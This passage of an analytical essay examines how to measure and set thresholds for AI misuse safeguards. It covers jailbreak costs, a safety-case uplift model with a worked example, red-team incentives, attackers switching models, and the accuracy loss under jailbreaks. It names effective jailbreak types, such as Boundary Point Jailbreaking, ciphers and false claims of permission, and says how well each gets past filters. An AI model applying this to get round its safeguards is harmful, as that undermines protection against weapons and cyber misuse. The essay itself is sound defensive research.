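If the cost of an attack halves every four months, a result meant to last a year needs eight times the budget, so the novice gets $8,000 instead of $1,000. Nobody has established how fast costs really fall, and better safeguards can raise them, as they did between the two models that AISI's experts timed.

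Giving the test attackers a bigger budget adds only a weak margin, however. Ten times the budget lets a random searcher make ten times as many tries. In FAR.AI's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert guidance raised the share of jailbreaks that were universal about 26-fold. A tester who can add only one kind of margin should probably give the attackers either more skill than the profile specifies or a description of the defence.

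A leak can suddenly cut an attacker's work from months to minutes, which no reasonable margin can cover, so attacker profiles need an expiry date. Six months seems a sensible maximum for cyber misuse, since the accounts Anthropic banned looked considerably riskier in the second half of its year of data than in the first. A published jailbreak, a new automated tool or a much more capable open-weight model should end a profile early and trigger a new test. Timm and colleagues plan similar updates to FAR.AI's leaderboard, adding results as new models come out and periodically changing the attacks.

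Retesting after a leak can be quick. The tester first runs the leaked jailbreak unchanged, then tries rewritten versions in case the developer has blocked only the exact text. Developers should also run previously leaked jailbreaks against each new model before release. This would have taken about 15 minutes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can retest it and warn people, but can't repair the copies they already have. The test before release therefore has to allow for every method that may appear while people still use the model, possibly for years. The worst-case argument is close to right for open-weight models, and developers should assume that attackers will eventually remove the model's refusals.

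### What worst-case testing costs

For a model that its developer can update, preparing for every conceivable attacker requires more computing and can inconvenience legitimate users. According to Anthropic, its first Constitutional Classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%, in addition to the extra refusals described earlier. Their successor needs only about 1% more computing, so strong protection doesn't have to add much to computing costs. But Anthropic built these filters for a narrow set of subjects, and the same strictness would be harder to justify in cybersecurity, where Oathout and colleagues say most people asking for help are defenders.

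Filters also struggle with attacks that look like ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections resembled normal workplace instructions, and that filters couldn't catch them without flagging many more harmless inputs. Stopping all of them would make the product much less useful. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of defence because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

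Extra refusals also achieve less when attackers can switch to another model. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. Making those two stricter would affect every legitimate security worker who uses them, but mostly only those attackers who need something the open-weight model can't do.

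Testers' time is limited too. A team that spends all its hours on an elaborate attack that nobody uses may never try a false claim of permission, which Cisco Talos found working for real attackers. Worst-case testing is supposed to include simple attacks too, but in practice testers have to decide what to try first. Attackers' resources are a good basis for that decision, because a working attack that needs few resources is available to the most people.

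Testers who assume an attacker with unlimited resources also cannot credit a safeguard for delay. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available, during which governments and companies can prepare. In late 2025, it estimated the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. A safeguard that held for those months would have provided most of its benefit, even if someone with unlimited resources could have broken it on the first day.

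## From attack cost to a deployment decision

A safeguard that delays attackers by three weeks could stop nearly all of them or hardly any, depending on how long they are willing to keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate risk from the effort an attack takes and how long attackers will persist. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

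The hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold T, such as a set number of expected deaths a year. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. That is up to 30 times the budget of the novice profiled earlier, and enough to cover FAR.AI's $14,000 lower bound for the best-defended models. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

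### Measuring the delay

The developer first needs a representative set of harmful requests. Experts on the threat write requests for each stage of causing the harm, in the proportions a malicious person would need them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to show that its safeguards refuse these as thoroughly as the real ones. The staff who build the safeguards never see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it.

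A red team of contractors hired for their skill at jailbreaking and participants in a public bounty programme then tries to get the requests answered. They can use whatever a novice could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They can also reword or split up requests and take them in any order. A novice would need the answers in a particular order, so the test underestimates the safeguards, which is safer than overestimating them.

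The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. Red-teamers learn their score and can submit again every five minutes. This feedback also favours the attacker, because a real novice gets no score and could lose weeks to a wrong answer. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the total number of requests fulfilled against hours worked, then combines these curves and extrapolates them.

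Account bans are tested separately because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, instead of banning red-teamers, the system notifies them of each ban it would have made and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks. Experts estimate how much faster illegal methods would be. For example, if getting a new account takes five days, a red-teamer who would have lost four accounts gets a 20-day penalty.

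The developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the next update, while a novice would have little use for more than about three answers a day. The test therefore updates the safeguards after every three answered requests.

### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues turn the delay into a risk estimate with what they call an uplift model. The risk in any scenario is

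R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, and p(t) the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The function f(t) is the willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how long attackers are prepared to spend. The uplift is the difference between two scenarios:

uplift = R(assistant with safeguards) − R(no assistant).

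(The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

The red team's results enter through the success curve. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days. Then

p(r/Q + E(r), with safeguards) = p(r/Q, without safeguards).

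A novice who makes three requests a day needs 20 days to make 60 requests. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 20.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. There are ten attempts a year, and each success kills 1,000 people. Evading the safeguards takes three days for every day of useful work, so the work takes four times as long. The middle columns give the chance of success.

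| Attacker gives up after | Share of attempts | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 15% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 16 months | 5% | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 30.5 | 255 | 48 |

With safeguards, attackers need four months to achieve what took one month without them, and 16 months to achieve what took four. The assistant adds 224.5 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 17.5 with them, so the safeguards remove about 92% of the uplift. If T is 20 deaths a year, the developer can release the assistant with safeguards. More than half of the remaining uplift comes from the 5% of attackers who persist for 16 months.

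The top row needs a correction that the published equations leave out. A month of effort with safeguards achieves about as much as a week without them, and Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks. Their formula would therefore give a success rate of zero, which is lower than the 0.1% for a novice with no assistant. But a novice slowed down this much would stop using the assistant, so the table uses 0.1%. Without this correction, the uplift would be 9.5 deaths instead of 17.5.

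The result also depends heavily on whether attackers have to spend time evading the safeguards once or repeatedly. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find, as one did for UK AISI's expert, and then keeps working, it adds less than a day to a four-month attempt, so the safeguards would hardly reduce the risk. If an update forces the attacker to spend another seven hours for each day's requests, on top of eight hours of other work, the attempt takes nearly twice as long. The developer therefore needs to know how long a jailbreak keeps working, as well as the published time to find the first one.

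The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above T. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass T, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. They assumed that news of the jailbreak wouldn't attract more attackers. The simulation doesn't apply to harms that someone can cause within days, and the researchers offer no solution for those.

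### Inputs that experts have to guess

The red team measures only E(r). Experts have to estimate most of the rest, and a plausible change in one estimate can reverse the decision. In the example, suppose that 10% of attackers rather than 5% persist for 16 months, and 75% rather than 80% give up after one month. The uplift rises from 17.5 to 27.5 deaths a year, which is above the threshold, even though the safeguards are as strong as before. Experts probably can't tell 5% from 10%, because so few people have ever attempted such an attack.

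Experiments with people can help estimate the success curves. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. But these scores are for written plans, all of which contained critical failures, so a developer can't use 63% as a probability of success. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from such results how much Claude would help with a project lasting months. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm should become standard practice, which would at least replace some guesses with data.

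Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts is the same with or without the assistant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead presents nine models of cyberattacks in which AI can change the number of attackers, how often they attack, and their chance of success. If the safeguarded assistant in the example increased attempts from ten to 15 a year, the expected deaths would be 72 and the uplift 41.5. A developer who used 15 attempts in both scenarios to be cautious would calculate an uplift of only 26, because the extra attempts would also raise the expected deaths without the assistant.

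A wide range of estimates can support a single conclusion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares dollar estimates for different ways of releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to a $1 billion statutory benchmark. The estimates for a release with safety filters run from $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion. This tenfold spread seems to come mainly from an assumption about how many extra attacks AI would enable. Even the lowest estimate is nearly eight times the benchmark, so narrowing the range wouldn't change the conclusion.

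Clymer and colleagues say they built a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The model is more dependable for comparing safeguards than for estimating deaths. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every estimate by the same factor, so the 92% reduction in the example doesn't depend on either.

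### What red-teamers are paid to do

The measured delay depends on how hard the red team tries. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and forbid them from owning shares in the developer because shareholders could profit from a release. They would also drop contractors who do much worse than the others, which should keep people working but could discourage slow research. UK AISI needed months to develop Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and a contractor who produced nothing for that long would probably lose the job.

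Bounty hunters get paid only if they succeed. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and reports an average of more than 100 active participants a month. Some people with a working jailbreak may still keep it to themselves. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a Substack essay, argues that attackers may save their best methods for more capable models. If so, tests and misuse records from today's models would make safeguards look stronger than they are. However, attackers who wait risk having an update block their method before they use it.

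Many participants will also stop before they find anything. If someone gives up after 40 hours, we know only that a jailbreak would have taken that person longer than 40 hours. Averaging only the successful times would ignore this and make the safeguards look too weak. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) proposes treating the time to a jailbreak as medical researchers treat survival times, with methods that can use unfinished attempts. A developer should still look at the fastest red-teamer separately, since one person's jailbreak could spread to everyone else.

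Even well-motivated people may be slower than software. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months. A novice doesn't have Anthropic's system, but could use a comparable tool if one became public.

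### Attackers who switch to another model

The uplift model follows an attacker who keeps using the same assistant. In practice, attackers can try several, as Timm and colleagues warn. If p₁(t), p₂(t) and so on are the chances of success with each available model, an attacker who knows which is best has a chance of

p(t) = max{p₁(t), p₂(t), …}.

Suppose a rival company in the example offers an equally capable assistant with no working safeguards. The expected number of deaths is then 255 a year whatever the first developer does. By the definition of uplift, the first developer's assistant adds no risk, even with no safeguards. Two careless companies could therefore each use the other's assistant to justify releasing their own.

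One solution is to calculate both of the risks that Anthropic distinguishes: the marginal risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose, and the absolute risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example, the marginal risk is zero, and the absolute risk is 17.5 deaths a year with good safeguards or 224.5 without any. A developer should have to meet the threshold for absolute risk, since otherwise the weakest company sets the standard for all the others. Governments also need to know the actual total risk, which neither measure gives.

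Not every attacker will switch successfully. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which people may give up or attract attention before they find a vulnerable model. Some may never learn which model is weakest. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) similarly argues that safeguards on open-weight models, which a skilled user can remove, can still be worthwhile if they deter enough opportunistic users to outweigh the inconvenience to people doing defensive work. The maximum in the formula is therefore a cautious assumption about novices and a more realistic one about organised groups.

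An attacker who switches to an unprotected model may also give up some ability in exchange for easier access. The unprotected model is less capable than a jailbroken version of the best model only if the jailbreak leaves the best model's ability intact.

### Whether jailbroken answers stay useful

Some jailbreaks get an answer but make it worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. They define the tax as

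tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The tax varied widely. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally got 94% of school mathematics questions right, but only about 8% under PAIR's repeated rewriting. Fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced its accuracy very little. An attack's success rate didn't predict its tax, and larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

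A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reached a different conclusion about capable models. The researchers ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of mostly biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. Part of the gap arises because many of the jailbreaks use ciphers, which stronger models decode better.

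The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues used only jailbreaks that don't need a second language model, which excludes PAIR and TAP, two of the most damaging attacks in the earlier study. A capable model might still answer badly if an attack distorts the question. But Zhu and colleagues tried the same kinds of jailbreak on weaker and stronger models, so their trend is good evidence that the tax shrinks as Claude models improve. Both groups also found that some attacks impose almost no tax.

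The average tax matters less than the tax on jailbreaks that get past the safeguards. Zhu and colleagues measured both on the three models that Anthropic protects with its biology filters:

| Jailbreak | Share of harmful prompts that got past the filter | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Best of the other prompt injections | 84% on two of the models | 10–14% |
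| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Near zero | Varies |

An attacker with Boundary Point Jailbreaking therefore gives up very little, while someone who has only a cipher loses a lot.

Even a small loss could add up over a long project. If someone needed 36 correct answers and couldn't recover from any mistake, a 2% loss on each answer would about halve the chance of getting them all right, and a 7.7% loss would cut it by about 94%. Real attackers can ask again or check some answers, so they would lose less. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to refuse nothing lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result, but a novice who doesn't know the answers couldn't reliably pick the best one.

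Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on a jailbreak making answers worse unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. Three months earlier, Anthropic had cited this kind of loss in its risk report as one reason its safeguards would still help if short conversations turned out to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer against what the unprotected assistant would give, so their method already accounts for the loss in quality from every jailbreak the red team finds. Subtracting a standard amount for that loss would count it twice.

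### Thresholds that developers use now

No major developer or institute appears to have published a rule that a model can be released only if breaking it takes more than a stated amount of money or time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), several of whose researchers worked on the safety case, has come closest to asking for one. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds on measured effectiveness would allow transparent decisions about release, but doesn't propose a number. AISI does measure how long breaking a model takes. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Without a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether six hours was acceptable.

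The companies' own standards are mostly expressed in words, not numbers. Anthropic requires protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" its more dangerous models, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized" before it deploys a highly capable model. Anthropic's risk report also describes its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The report does have a numerical threshold for the planning trial, a 2.8-fold improvement in scores, but this helps decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, not whether those safeguards are strong enough.

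Two newer schemes take cost into account indirectly. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires models to resist known, easily available attacks that other developers already block. FAR.AI's leaderboard lists prices, but passing doesn't depend on a price threshold. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that adds up scores for how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that gives no capability beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use or obtain. The scale rates individual jailbreaks, so it can't show whether a model as a whole is safe to release.

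AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch because of an alleged, narrow cyber jailbreak. In an uplift model, such a jailbreak would matter only if it saved attackers enough time to change their chance of success. A government might reasonably act before anyone has done that calculation, but if a threshold had been agreed in advance, the developer would know what it has to show to restore access.

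A threshold on attack cost also has no effect where the safeguards are switched off. The last claim in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues is that the safeguards will stay in place throughout deployment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large exception. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous users, so the risk per chat was probably lower. But a contractor who wanted help with a biological weapon would have had no filter to break, so the developer would have to estimate that risk separately.
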